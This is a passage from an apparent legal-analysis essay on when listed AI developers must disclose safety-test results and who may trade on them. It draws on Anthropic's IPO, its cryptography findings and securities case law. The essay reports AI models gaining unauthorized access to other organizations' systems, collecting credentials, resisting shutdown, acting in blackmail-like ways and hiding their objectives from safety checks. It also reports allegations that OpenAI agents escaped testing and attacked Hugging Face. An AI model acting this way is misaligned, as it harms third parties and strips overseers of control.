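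Even specialists could not tell from the warning what AI companies had found. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked the warning to the lattice papers, which had come out two days earlier. The experts Geller (2026) interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The Financial Times reported on December 3 that unpublished findings were behind the warning, and the companies confirmed this two days later. The best outside confirmation of the discovery comes from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, quotes him calling the discovery new and valid, though not an immediate threat.

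### The rumors and the share price

Investors knew almost none of this in November and had only gossip to go on. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes vague social media posts by employees and claims by researchers that they had seen the findings. On Saturday, November 28, the Guardian reported that leading AI companies had significant undisclosed cryptography findings that might upend the security of the internet. Some people online went further and said that Anthropic had broken RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods, but nobody had broken RSA-2048, its common modern form.

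On Monday morning Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The company was also moving more than 100 employees out of the teams that build its models, and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares opened about 7% higher.

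Reuters then reported, also on Monday, that Anthropic was planning an announcement about the security of post-quantum encryption. The shares rose as high as $107 that day, 36% more than five days before, according to *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking* (Tangermann, 2026). The papers came out only that evening, so everyone who bought during the day without having seen the drafts was guessing at what they contained.

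### Why one day's price cannot settle the matter

The press gave two explanations for Monday's rise. Nolan's article linked it to the training delay, while Tangermann thought the encryption rumors were the largest of several factors. Neither had a way to separate the effect of the delay from that of the rumors.

The false rumor may have pushed up the price on its own. If investors paid more because they thought Anthropic had broken RSA, the rise shows how much they would value a company that could do so, but it gives little evidence of how they would value a theoretical attack on lattices.

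The training delay makes the price harder to interpret because the delay could have raised or lowered it. A late model usually means late revenue. But investors may have been glad that Anthropic was protecting its models from theft, or may have taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be very powerful.

The rise may also have been partly a rebound. A scandal involving the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia had triggered a wide sell-off in AI stocks, and Anthropic's shares had fallen well below their offer price the previous week. A 36% rise to $107 implies a starting price of about $79. Some of that recovery probably came before the weekend, and it might have continued on Monday without any news about encryption.

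Economists who want to isolate the effect of one piece of news often use an event study. They look at a hundred or more earlier trading days to estimate how the share normally moves with the market:

normal return = α + β × market return.

Here β measures how strongly the share follows the market, and α is its average return when the market is flat. The "abnormal" return is the actual return on the day of the news minus the normal return. The economists then check whether it is large compared with the share's usual daily swings. Anthropic had traded on only six days before November 30, and it had lost more than 10% on one of them. That is far too few days for a useful estimate of β or of the usual swing.

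The main problem is that a single abnormal return reflects several causes, and more data would not solve it. Suppose, for illustration, that the return was 10%. Monday's price would be the same whether the rumor added 12 percentage points, the rebound added 3 and the delay subtracted 5, or the rumor added nothing, the delay added 4 and the rebound added 6.

Minute-by-minute prices help measure the effect of news that arrives at a known moment. Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 within three minutes of the joint statement on December 5, so the statement very likely caused the small rise. The rumors about Anthropic spread over a weekend, when the Nasdaq was closed. Amodei made his announcement before it opened on Monday, so the first price of the day reflected both the rumors and the announcement.

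The record of December 3 is slightly better evidence that investors valued the ability itself. If the false rumor had been the only reason for Monday's rise, the shares should have fallen once experts had read the papers. Instead they rose 15% above Monday's high. But the government's warning had revived the idea that AI companies had found something serious, so some investors may still have believed an exaggerated account of what the companies had found.

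### Which finding was more likely to be material

Taken alone, the lattice papers are a weak candidate for material nonpublic information. They endangered no customer's data, and Anthropic did not connect them with any delay to a product. An investor might reasonably have cared about them as a sign of what the unreleased models could do, but the same argument would apply to almost any impressive piece of mathematics.

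The case that the unpublished weaknesses are material is stronger, partly because of how Anthropic and OpenAI responded to them. Both companies restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and moved up the switch to post-quantum encryption on their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Under the test of probability and magnitude, these decisions are useful evidence that insiders took the matter seriously. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. If that is right, a finding that alarms the NSA could keep a product off the market, and investors would want to know that.

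It is hard to say what Anthropic itself stood to gain or lose. It does not sell codebreaking, and weak encryption would mostly harm other people, such as bitcoin owners, whose transactions rely on elliptic curve mathematics for protection. By the afternoon of December 5 bitcoin was trading near $43,200, more than 25% below its close on December 1, the day before the government's warning. The companies have not said whether the weaknesses affect bitcoin, and the warning may not explain the whole fall. Still, advance knowledge of the finding may have been worth more to a bitcoin trader than to someone trading Anthropic's shares.

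### Buying before the news

An Anthropic employee who knew about the unpublished weaknesses in November could have made money by buying shares. If she had bought at $79 and sold at $107 on November 30, she would have made about 35% within days from a finding that the NSA considered a significant threat. People who worry about insider trading on safety tests usually imagine an employee who sells before bad news comes out.

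Suppose a colleague had seen only the lattice papers. On Monday he would have known that the coming announcement was far less dramatic than the rumors. Knowing that a popular rumor is false can be material too, and buyers at $107 would have liked to know it. He might have sold his shares that day, expecting a fall, and missed the rise to $123.18. Missing the rise would not show that the information was immaterial, because a court would ask how important it looked to a reasonable investor when he traded.

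A listed developer that looks only for suspicious sales after a bad test result would therefore miss some relevant trades. Purchases, such as those in *Texas Gulf*, may be easier to interpret than sales, because an employee who already owns a lot of company stock seldom needs more.

Public criticism of the episode has mostly been about security. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the government should brief cryptographers and let them talk. He also wants NIST, the civilian standards agency, to speak for the government instead of the NSA. A search of news coverage found no regulator, lawyer or commentator who raised insider trading or selective disclosure in connection with the episode.

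## When a listed developer must disclose a test result

Anthropic's shares had been trading for sixteen days when the company confirmed that its researchers had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. Its earlier silence was not in itself illegal. A US company may keep a material fact secret unless a specific rule requires disclosure, and no SEC rule mentions safety tests. Whether a developer must publish a result depends mainly on what the company is doing at the time and what it has already said, and less on how alarming the result is.

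### Silence and half-truths

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored a heavy fuel oil containing about 3% sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations agency capped the sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5%, starting in 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for the oil had declined. Its shares fell 41%. Moab, an investor, sued under Rule 10b-5(b), which covers untrue and misleading statements. It argued that another SEC rule required Macquarie to describe known trends, so its silence about the cap was enough for fraud.

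The justices unanimously disagreed. Rule 10b-5(b) forbids a company to omit facts if the omission makes its "statements made" misleading, so a plaintiff must first identify a statement. Justice Sotomayor compared pure silence to a child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to a child who tells them he had dessert.

If the developer with the failing pathogen filter has never said anything about the filter, its shareholders can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over the silence. But if it has announced that the filter blocked 99% of harmful requests in testing, and it knows that testers later got past it with one simple trick, it has probably told a half-truth. Courts usually consider a line such as "we take biosecurity seriously" too vague to mislead anyone. A misleading statement doesn't have to appear in an SEC filing. *Texas Gulf* was partly about a press release,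 and a system card or a chief executive's blog post could also count if investors would rely on it.

After *Macquarie*, the SEC can still punish companies that omit information its rules require. The Court did not decide whether silence alone can violate the other parts of Rule 10b-5, which cover fraudulent schemes.

An older case, *Gallagher v. Abbott Laboratories* (2001), shows how much a company may keep to itself. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had found problems at Abbott's diagnostics division for years, and on March 17, 1999 it sent Abbott a letter threatening severe consequences. Abbott later paid a $100 million fine. Shareholders argued that Abbott should have told them about the letter at once. The federal appeals court in Chicago ruled against them because US law requires companies to report periodically, not continuously. Abbott had filed its annual report eight days before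 the letter arrived, so the report could not have mentioned it.

Nasdaq's listing rules look much stricter because they require companies to disclose promptly any material information that would reasonably be expected to affect the share price. However, they allow delay if the company can keep the matter confidential and early publication would damage its legitimate plans, and shareholders cannot sue to enforce them. The exchange can halt trading, and it can press a company for an announcement when rumors move the share price, as they seem to have moved Anthropic's on November 30. European Union law puts the burden on the listed company, which must publish inside information as soon as possible unless it meets the conditions for delay.

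### Rules that require disclosure

| Occasion | What the company must disclose | How this could reach a test result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offering shares to the public | Material facts that SEC rules call for, and any needed to prevent a half-truth | The next model's filter fails, and the prospectus relies on that model for growth |
| Annual and interim reports | Known trends and uncertainties; material changes in risk | A failed test will probably delay a release |
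| Form 8-K | Events on a fixed list | A thief copies the model |
| Any public statement | Facts needed to keep the statement from misleading | A system card reports the good test and omits the bad one |
| Buying or selling its own shares | Its material nonpublic information, unless it stays out of the market | The company buys back shares after a secret breakthrough |

The strictest rules apply to offerings. Section 11 of the Securities Act makes a company liable if its registration statement, when it took effect, omitted a material fact that the rules required. In *Macquarie* the justices noted that section 11, unlike Rule 10b-5(b), creates liability for a failure to speak. Directors, the officers who sign and the underwriting banks are liable too, but unlike the company, they have a defense if they can show that they investigated with reasonable care.

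Damages may still be small, because section 11 compensates buyers only for losses measured from the offering price. An investor who bought Anthropic shares at $83 and still held them at $123 had lost nothing. Those who sold in the $70s in late November lost several dollars a share, but Anthropic could argue that the wider sell-off in AI stocks caused the loss.

Section 11 is a poor remedy for failing to disclose the cryptography findings, even if they were material and Anthropic had them before the offering, because it protects buyers, not sellers. The shares rose when rumors of the findings spread, so the people with a grievance would be those who had sold too cheaply. They might include existing shareholders who sold in the IPO itself, since Anthropic registered shares for "selling stockholders" alongside its own.

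After an offering, the most important duty comes from Item 303 of the SEC's Regulation S-K, the rule at issue in *Macquarie*. In periodic reports, companies must describe known trends or uncertainties that are "reasonably likely" to have a material effect on sales or income. The SEC has said this threshold is lower than "more likely than not" but higher than "remote", and that it differs from the test of probability and magnitude. A 10% chance of a costly delay might therefore be material enough to bar an employee from trading, but not likely enough that the company must disclose it in its next report. Anthropic's first annual report is due in early 2027.

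A listed company must file Form 8-K within four business days of certain events, such as the end of a major contract or the departure of its chief executive. A bad test result is not on the list, though a company may use the form to announce anything it likes. Material cybersecurity incidents have been on the list since December 2023. For these incidents, the four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, and it may not unreasonably delay that decision.

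The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorized event, on or through the company's own systems, that endangers those systems or the information in them. The theft of a valuable model would qualify. If a model breaks into someone else's computers during a test, the rule may not apply, because the danger is to another organization. A model that took over its own developer's servers would be more likely to qualify, because the definition doesn't require a human intruder.

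Finally, a company that trades in its own shares must, like any other insider, disclose what it knows or refrain from trading. In 2018 the oil refiner Andeavor bought back $250 million of its shares shortly before its chief executive resumed talks about selling the company at a higher price. The SEC charged it with weak internal controls, which are easier to prove than fraud, and Andeavor paid $20 million in 2020. A developer that bought back shares without asking its safety team about its latest findings could face a similar charge.

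### The Google+ bug and Cambridge Analytica

Two decisions about privacy from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, come closest to the situation of a developer that knows about a technical failure and does not disclose it.

In March 2018 Google's engineers discovered a bug in Google+, the company's social network. For about three years it had let outside app developers read profile data that users had chosen not to make public. Google estimated from only two weeks of records that up to 500,000 accounts were affected. It found no evidence that anyone had misused the data. Facebook was in the middle of its Cambridge Analytica scandal that month, and Google's legal and policy staff warned in a memo that disclosing the bug would bring "immediate regulatory interest". According to the shareholders who later sued, senior executives saw the memo and decided not to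 disclose the bug.

Google fixed the bug. Its parent, Alphabet, had warned in its annual report that privacy failures could harm the business. In quarterly reports in April and July, Alphabet told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the bug in October, and Alphabet's shares fell.

A trial judge dismissed the suit. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Ninth Circuit revived the part about the two quarterly reports. It held that a warning about what might happen can mislead investors when the company knows it already has. Alphabet argued that it had fixed the bug before filing the reports. The court thought that this didn't settle the matter, because Google's business depends on users' trust and three years of exposure mattered even after the fix. It rejected the claims about vaguer promises to protect privacy. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to settle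 for $350 million without admitting wrongdoing, so no jury decided whether the reports were misleading.

*In re Facebook* (2023) went a little further. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Facebook learned of this in 2015. But its annual report for 2016 warned that improper access to user data "could" harm its business, as if no such access had occurred. When newspapers published the full story in March 2018, the shares fell almost 18% in a week.

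Facebook argued that its warning was about harm to the business, and that there had been none in early 2017. One of the three judges agreed, but the other two held that presenting the misuse as hypothetical could mislead even while its effect on the business was unknown. The Supreme Court heard argument in Facebook's appeal in November 2024 and dismissed the case later that month without a ruling, so the decision stands. Facebook had already paid $100 million in 2019 to settle a separate SEC case over the same wording.

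A developer could argue that a test result differs from both cases because users there had lost control of real data, whereas a filter that fails in a laboratory has exposed nobody to anything. The distinction works for some results, such as a finding about a model that has never been used outside the company. It is weaker if the filter already protects a product on sale, because the test then shows that the filter does fail, and the only open question is whether anyone has exploited the failure. Google was in the same position, since it knew the data had been exposed and knew of no misuse.

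Courts elsewhere have been more lenient with companies. Yum! Brands, the owner of KFC, had a laboratory test the chicken it bought in China, and in 2010 and 2011 eight batches from one supplier failed because of drug residues. Yum did not tell investors. It praised its food safety standards and warned that food safety problems might occur. After Chinese television reported the story, shareholders sued and lost. In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and three other states, reasoned that risk factors describe possible future harms and do not indicate whether any have already occurred. The opinion is unpublished and does not bind later courts, but the facts closely resemble those of a failed AI safety test. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in San Francisco, so they would do better to plan for the Ninth Circuit's view.

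### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic wrote its prospectus after these rulings. Its risk factors run to about 69,800 words, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors, compared with 38 for SpaceX.

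After *Alphabet* and *Facebook*, the tense of each warning matters more than how many pages the warnings fill. Anthropic wrote several of its most serious warnings in the past tense. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills reported that one of them used a password it had found to get administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight. It also told investors that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways that resembled blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down.

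Other warnings are conditional. Anthropic warned that its models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. It also said that Claude writes a growing share of its code and does more and more of its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behavior "could undermine that work". Another passage combines a change that has already happened with a risk that may follow. Anthropic said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

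Anthropic also openly described its dispute with the US government, most of which was already public. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and in September a divided appeals court upheld the designation. Anthropic warned that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay purchases.

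On November 2, a week after the first filing, Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which updated its accounts and added a sentence about its own forecasts. Anthropic wrote that internal estimates and expectations for future models indicated that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Rijo (2026) noted the new wording in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. This is a rare case of a developer putting an unpublished internal judgment about capabilities into a securities filing. Section 11 is a likely reason, since the company would be liable for omissions in the document on the day it took effect and so had a strong incentive to keep adding what it knew.

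Critics said the document gave too little attention to some risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most alignment problems as ordinary engineering and played down the danger "quite a lot". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that the company said little about risks to everyone else. The same is true of any prospectus, since the SEC's form asks what could hurt the investment.

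Some of Anthropic's staff had been blunter. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The State of AI, an online publication that quoted the remarks, pointed out that talk of extinction had few consequences for Anthropic as long as it appeared in essays and interviews. Officers and directors sign what appears in a prospectus. But a shareholder who claimed that Anthropic had hidden such views would struggle to prove it, because Hubinger had published them.

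### Do broad warnings protect the company?

In a future lawsuit, Anthropic could argue that one more bad result should not have surprised shareholders. Before they bought, it had told them that its products might threaten humanity, that its models had already broken into other people's computers, and that it might lose the ability to check them. Courts accept a version of this argument. Specific warnings can neutralize an optimistic forecast printed beside them, and Congress has created a safe harbor for forecasts that carry meaningful cautions.

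The statutory safe harbor for forward-looking statements does not cover initial public offerings, so it does not protect predictions in an IPO prospectus. More importantly, warnings protect predictions, not misleading statements about the present. If a company writes in January that "we expect to release the model in March, but safety tests may delay it," the warning protects it if a test goes wrong in February, but not if a test had already gone wrong in December.

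A long list of warnings can make the problem worse, because a reader of 69,800 words can't tell which "may" refers to a remote possibility and which refers to something that has already happened. The statement that Anthropic's researchers' ability to measure alignment "may decline" was an honest warning if they only feared a decline, but it would look much like Facebook's "could" if they had already recorded a clear one. Similarly, "may imminently meet" was accurate if the company was close to its threshold in November and misleading if it had already crossed it. There is no public evidence that it had.

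The broad warnings probably protect Anthropic against complaints about dangers it only suspected. They offer much less protection if it already had a specific result, and less still the more that result contradicts the wording of a particular warning.

Hindsight makes many statements look worse than they were. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would not slow development unless the rest of the industry did too. Eleven days after listing, the company announced its training delay. To challenge the prospectus over this, a shareholder would have to show that Anthropic had already decided on the delay, or thought it likely, when the prospectus took effect, rather than changing its mind in late November.

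### California's complaint against OpenAI

A state can sue a developer over a gap between its public assurances and its internal knowledge without using securities law. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and public nuisance. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days.

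California's case is that OpenAI's practices did not match its public statements. The company had repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments they could not escape. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI deliberately left protections off its experimental models, did not comply with its own policies, and in the weeks before the attack "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' computers. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state also alleges that similar attacks compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that the company recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

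The allegations resemble those in *Alphabet*, but they are easier to prove under consumer law. California has to show that the public was likely to be deceived, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anyone bought a share and lost money. A shareholder suing under Rule 10b-5 would have to prove all of that. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed the signs, and the shareholder would have to choose which. Ignoring them may have made OpenAI's assurances knowing or reckless half-truths, while missing them would be carelessness, which isn't enough for fraud. A court would also want to compare the date OpenAI learned of each of the 80 incidents with the dates of its assurances.

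If OpenAI goes public in 2027, its risk factors would have to disclose that its agents have escaped from a test. After this admission, a warning that they "could" escape would be hard to defend.

### Changes at the SEC since 2025

Much of the enforcement against half-truths comes through private lawsuits, and the SEC has made these easier for companies to avoid. In September 2025 it announced that it would no longer delay an IPO because the company's charter or bylaws require shareholders to arbitrate. Arbitration is private, and such clauses usually rule out class actions like the one that cost Alphabet $350 million. The new policy may matter little for Anthropic, which is incorporated in Delaware. Since August 2025, Delaware's corporate law has allowed a company to limit where shareholders bring such claims, as long as they can still use at least one court in the state. Many lawyers read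 this as a ban on mandatory arbitration. Companies incorporated elsewhere may have more freedom to require it.

Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, has also supported letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter. Alphabet's misleading statements were in quarterly reports filed within four months of the bug's discovery. On a half-yearly schedule, a developer would have to decide less often whether its risks had changed, and employees would spend longer holding information that investors lacked.

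In December 2025 a committee that advises the SEC on behalf of investors recommended guidance on how companies should describe the effects of AI on their business. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins was unenthusiastic about the idea and argued that the existing general rules can handle new technologies.

### When the law allows or requires secrecy

Some test results would help terrorists or foreign governments if a company published them. Securities law makes limited allowance for this.

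Rule 0-6 under the Securities Exchange Act forbids companies to include classified information in their filings, even if other rules require it. The company must normally file instead a statement from the responsible agency that the information is classified or that a decision on classification is pending. A similar rule covers prospectuses. Neither rule applies just because a finding is dangerous or an official would prefer that the company not disclose it. Under the executive order on classification, agencies can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a private laboratory's own discovery does not become classified automatically. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the government about the cryptographic weaknesses, but consultation alone would not make Rule 0-6 apply.

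A company must not mislead, even when a test result is classified. If a developer is not allowed to disclose that a safeguard failed a secret test, the safest course is to stop praising the safeguard.

A company may delay its Form 8-K about a cybersecurity incident if the US Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days. The Attorney General can extend it by up to another 30 days, and by a further 60 in extraordinary cases of national security. To delay beyond those 120 days, the company needs an order from the SEC. This exception would suit the theft of a dangerous model, but it doesn't cover a test result that a company must disclose under another rule, such as Item 303.

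Developers will more often want to keep quiet about confidential feedback from government testers. The best guide is *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), a Second Circuit decision about a multiple sclerosis drug. FDA staff had repeatedly told Sanofi they were worried that patients in its trials knew which treatment they were getting. Sanofi told investors that it expected approval and did not mention the criticism. When the FDA published its concerns in November 2013, a security whose payout depended partly on timely approval lost more than 60% of its value. The FDA rejected the drug the next month and approved it a year later.

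The investors lost because Sanofi had stated an opinion, and an opinion does not become misleading just because the speaker knows a fact that points the other way. It would mislead if investors took it to rest on something untrue, for example if Sanofi had said that the FDA was happy with the trials. The judges added that these were sophisticated investors, who knew that regulators and drug companies argue throughout an application, and that the FDA had publicly said it preferred trials in which patients do not know their treatment.

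By the same reasoning, an AI developer could say that it believes its safeguards are adequate while testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are still raising objections, if it sincerely believes this and the objections do not contradict its stated basis. It could not say that the testers had found no serious problems. This reasoning favors developers a little less than it favored Sanofi, because drug investors have had decades to learn what the FDA wants and how often it objects. Buyers of AI shares know far less about what government testers look for, and may reasonably take a confident statement about safety to mean that nobody in government has disagreed.

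## Who may not trade on a test result or pass it on

A developer may lawfully keep a test result secret, but the people who know it aren't therefore free to trade on it. No US statute defines insider trading. Judges have built most of the rules from the general ban on securities fraud, so liability usually requires that the trader deceived somebody. How the trader learned the secret matters more than how valuable it was, so some people can lawfully trade on a finding that others can't.

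### Insiders, misappropriators and tippers

Vincent Chiarella worked for a New York printer that prepared takeover documents. The bidders left out the names of the companies they wanted to buy, but he deduced them from other details, bought the shares and made about $30,000. In 1980 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction. A company's directors, officers and employees owe a duty to its shareholders, so they must disclose what they know before trading in its shares or not trade at all. Chiarella owed no such duty to the strangers who sold him their shares, and having secret information did not by itself make his trading a crime.

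James O'Hagan was a partner in a Minneapolis law firm whose client was planning to buy Pillsbury, the food company. He bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million. Like Chiarella, he was a stranger to the sellers, but in 1997 the Court held that he had defrauded his firm and its client by secretly using their information for himself. This theory, called misappropriation, would probably cover what Chiarella did if he did it today. The Court accepted that if O'Hagan had told both the firm and the client that he was going to trade, he would have deceived nobody, and Rule 10b-5 would not have applied.

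The leading case on tipping is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dirks v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1983), which made liability depend on whether the tipper personally benefits from giving the tip. The benefit does not have to be money. Maher Kara, a banker at Citigroup, told his brother about clients' upcoming deals. Once, when Kara offered him money, the brother asked for information instead. The brother told Bassam Salman, a relative by marriage, about the deals, and Salman traded on them. Salman argued that Kara had received nothing in return. In 2016 the Court unanimously ruled against Salman, because giving a secret to a relative who trades on it is much like trading and then giving the relative the profit.

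### Employees, evaluators, cloud companies and families

| Person who learns the result | Why the law may forbid a trade in the developer's shares | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employee of a listed developer | She is an insider | She sells after reading that a filter fails |
| Contracted evaluator | He is an insider while he works for the company, or he misappropriates its information | He buys after a model does far better than expected |
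| Engineer at a cloud company that hosts the model | She misappropriates a customer's information | She sells after the customer cancels a launch |
| Employee's husband | He abuses her confidence, or she gives him a tip | He sells after a conversation over dinner |

Junior staff have the same duty as directors. In 1965 an SEC commissioner said that the agency should not normally sue rank-and-file employees, or outsiders such as analysts and reporters. The Supreme Court later quoted him in *Dirks*, a case against an analyst, to show how unreliable such assurances are.

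Whether outside evaluators count as insiders depends on the terms of their work. A footnote in *Dirks* treats lawyers, accountants and consultants as insiders if they work for the company, learn its secrets to do that work and must keep them confidential. A paid testing firm fits this description well. A nonprofit group that tests a model for its own research may not be working for the developer. In that case, the case against someone who traded would probably rest on misappropriation and on whatever he had promised.

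Under an SEC rule, a promise of confidentiality is enough to create the necessary duty, but one court doubted this. In 2004 the head of an internet search company told Mark Cuban, a large shareholder, about a coming share sale that would dilute his stake. Cuban then sold his shares. A Texas judge dismissed the SEC's case in 2009 because Cuban had at most agreed to keep the news secret, which isn't the same as agreeing not to trade. An appeals court revived the case, and a jury cleared him in 2013. A developer can avoid this argument if its contracts with evaluators and cloud companies bar their staff from trading on what they learn.

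Family members can be liable even when the employee did nothing wrong. Tyler Loudon's wife worked on acquisitions at BP. He overheard her calls while they were both working from home, bought shares in a company that BP was about to buy, and made about $1.76 million. He pleaded guilty in 2024. BP fired his wife, although the authorities did not accuse her of anything.

People who find information out for themselves are much freer to trade on it. In 2016 a security firm called MedSec found flaws in St. Jude Medical's heart devices and took its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm. Muddy Waters sold St. Jude's shares short, which means it sold borrowed shares hoping to buy them back more cheaply, and then published the findings. St. Jude sued for defamation, but the SEC brought no insider trading case. By the same logic, a hobbyist who discovers a serious jailbreak through an ordinary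 Claude account can probably trade on it, as long as he doesn't lie about it or break into anything, but an Anthropic employee who found the same jailbreak a week earlier cannot.

### Ronald Secrist and Equity Funding

*Dirks* matters to AI employees for another reason, which is that the man who gave the tip was a whistleblower.

Ronald Secrist had been an officer of Equity Funding of America, which sold life insurance and mutual funds. In March 1973 he told Raymond Dirks, who analyzed insurance stocks at a New York brokerage, that fraud had vastly inflated the company's assets. He said other employees had already complained to regulators and nothing had happened. He urged Dirks to check the story and make it public.

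Dirks flew to Los Angeles and interviewed people at Equity Funding. Senior managers denied the fraud, but some employees confirmed it. He pressed the Wall Street Journal's local bureau chief to write about it. The bureau chief did not believe that anyone could have hidden a fraud so large, and feared a libel suit. Dirks meanwhile talked openly to clients and other investors, and five investment advisers sold more than $16 million of the company's securities. The shares fell from $26 to less than $15 in two weeks. The New York Stock Exchange halted trading, California officials seized the company's records and found the fraud, and Equity Funding collapsed. A grand jury later indicted 22 people, all of whom pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial on at least one count.

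The SEC, which had received allegations about the company as early as 1971, then took action against Dirks. It only censured him, in recognition of his important role in exposing the fraud, but it held that anyone who knowingly receives inside information takes on the insider's duty. The Solicitor General, who represents the United States in the Supreme Court, disagreed with the SEC and urged the justices to rule for Dirks.

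In Dirks v. SEC, the Supreme Court ruled for Dirks by six votes to three. A person who receives a tip takes on the insider's duty to shareholders only if the insider breached that duty by giving the tip, and the insider breaches it only if he "personally will benefit, directly or indirectly, from his disclosure". Courts should look for objective signs of a benefit, such as money, a better reputation that will lead to higher earnings, an exchange of favors, or a gift to a relative or friend who trades. Secrist, the insider who tipped Dirks, received no such benefit and wanted to expose a fraud. He therefore had not breached his duty to shareholders, and Dirks had not taken one on.

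Justice Blackmun wrote in dissent that Secrist wanted Dirks's clients to sell, so that the price would crash and the authorities would have to act. The people who bought from those clients lost their money, and Blackmun argued that it made no difference to them whether Secrist had gained anything. He also noted that Secrist had gone to New York insurance regulators on the day he met Dirks, and that their warning, passed from state to state, led to a surprise audit that found $22 million missing. The majority replied that somebody was going to lose anyway, and that Secrist and Dirks had stopped the fraud from hurting many more investors.

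The ruling gives considerable protection to the engineer who calls a reporter about the failing pathogen filter. If she wants only to warn the public and gets nothing in return, she is not a tipper, even if somebody at the newspaper sells shares before the article appears. She may still have broken her employment contract, and her employer may be able to fire her for it. The test does not depend on whether the secret is a fraud, so it should cover a danger that the company has never lied about. But the majority repeatedly stressed how unusual the facts were, and a court might give less protection to someone who was not exposing a fraud.

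Copying Secrist's method would be much riskier for her. An employee who wants to stop a release might tell a hedge fund about the filter, hoping that a falling share price will frighten the board. Under the opinion, an intention to benefit the particular recipient is one sign of a personal benefit, and a prosecutor could easily find that intention in a private call to a fund manager.

### Could an SEC award count as a personal benefit?

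The Court decided *Dirks* 27 years before Congress created the current SEC whistleblower awards, so it never considered an insider like Secrist who expected the government to pay him. An award is certainly a "pecuniary gain", the opinion's first example of a benefit. Under a literal reading of the test, a whistleblower who expects an award might therefore count as a tipper.

The ban on tipping does not cover an employee who reports only to the SEC. Tipping is a way of trading through somebody else, and the SEC will not trade on her report. She also does not deceive shareholders by reporting a suspected fraud to the agency that polices fraud. Congress passed a specific statute in 2010 that rewards such reports, and a court is very unlikely to read a more general statute from 1934 as forbidding them.

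The question is harder if she also tells someone who trades. Suppose the engineer reports to the SEC and then tells an analyst as well, because bad publicity might push the agency to act. The analyst's clients sell. Suppose, with invented figures, that her report alone has a 2% chance of earning a $5 million award and that the publicity raises this to 4%. Talking to the analyst is then worth

(0.04 − 0.02) × $5 million = $100,000

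to her on average. That looks like an indirect benefit from the disclosure.

She could answer that the SEC pays for what she tells the SEC, and that the analyst has paid her nothing. The opinion quotes a law professor's description of the typical tipper as someone who is in effect selling information to its recipient, which she is not doing. Vollmer (2021) would probably take her side. In *Explaining Dirks*, he draws on drafts of the opinion in Justice Powell's papers to argue that courts, prosecutors and the SEC have stretched personal benefit to cover remote and speculative returns. An award that may arrive years later, if at all, is highly speculative. But his complaint is that they do read the test broadly, so she still has reason to worry. She can avoid the problem by keeping the information away from people who are likely to trade.

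### Selling short and then reporting

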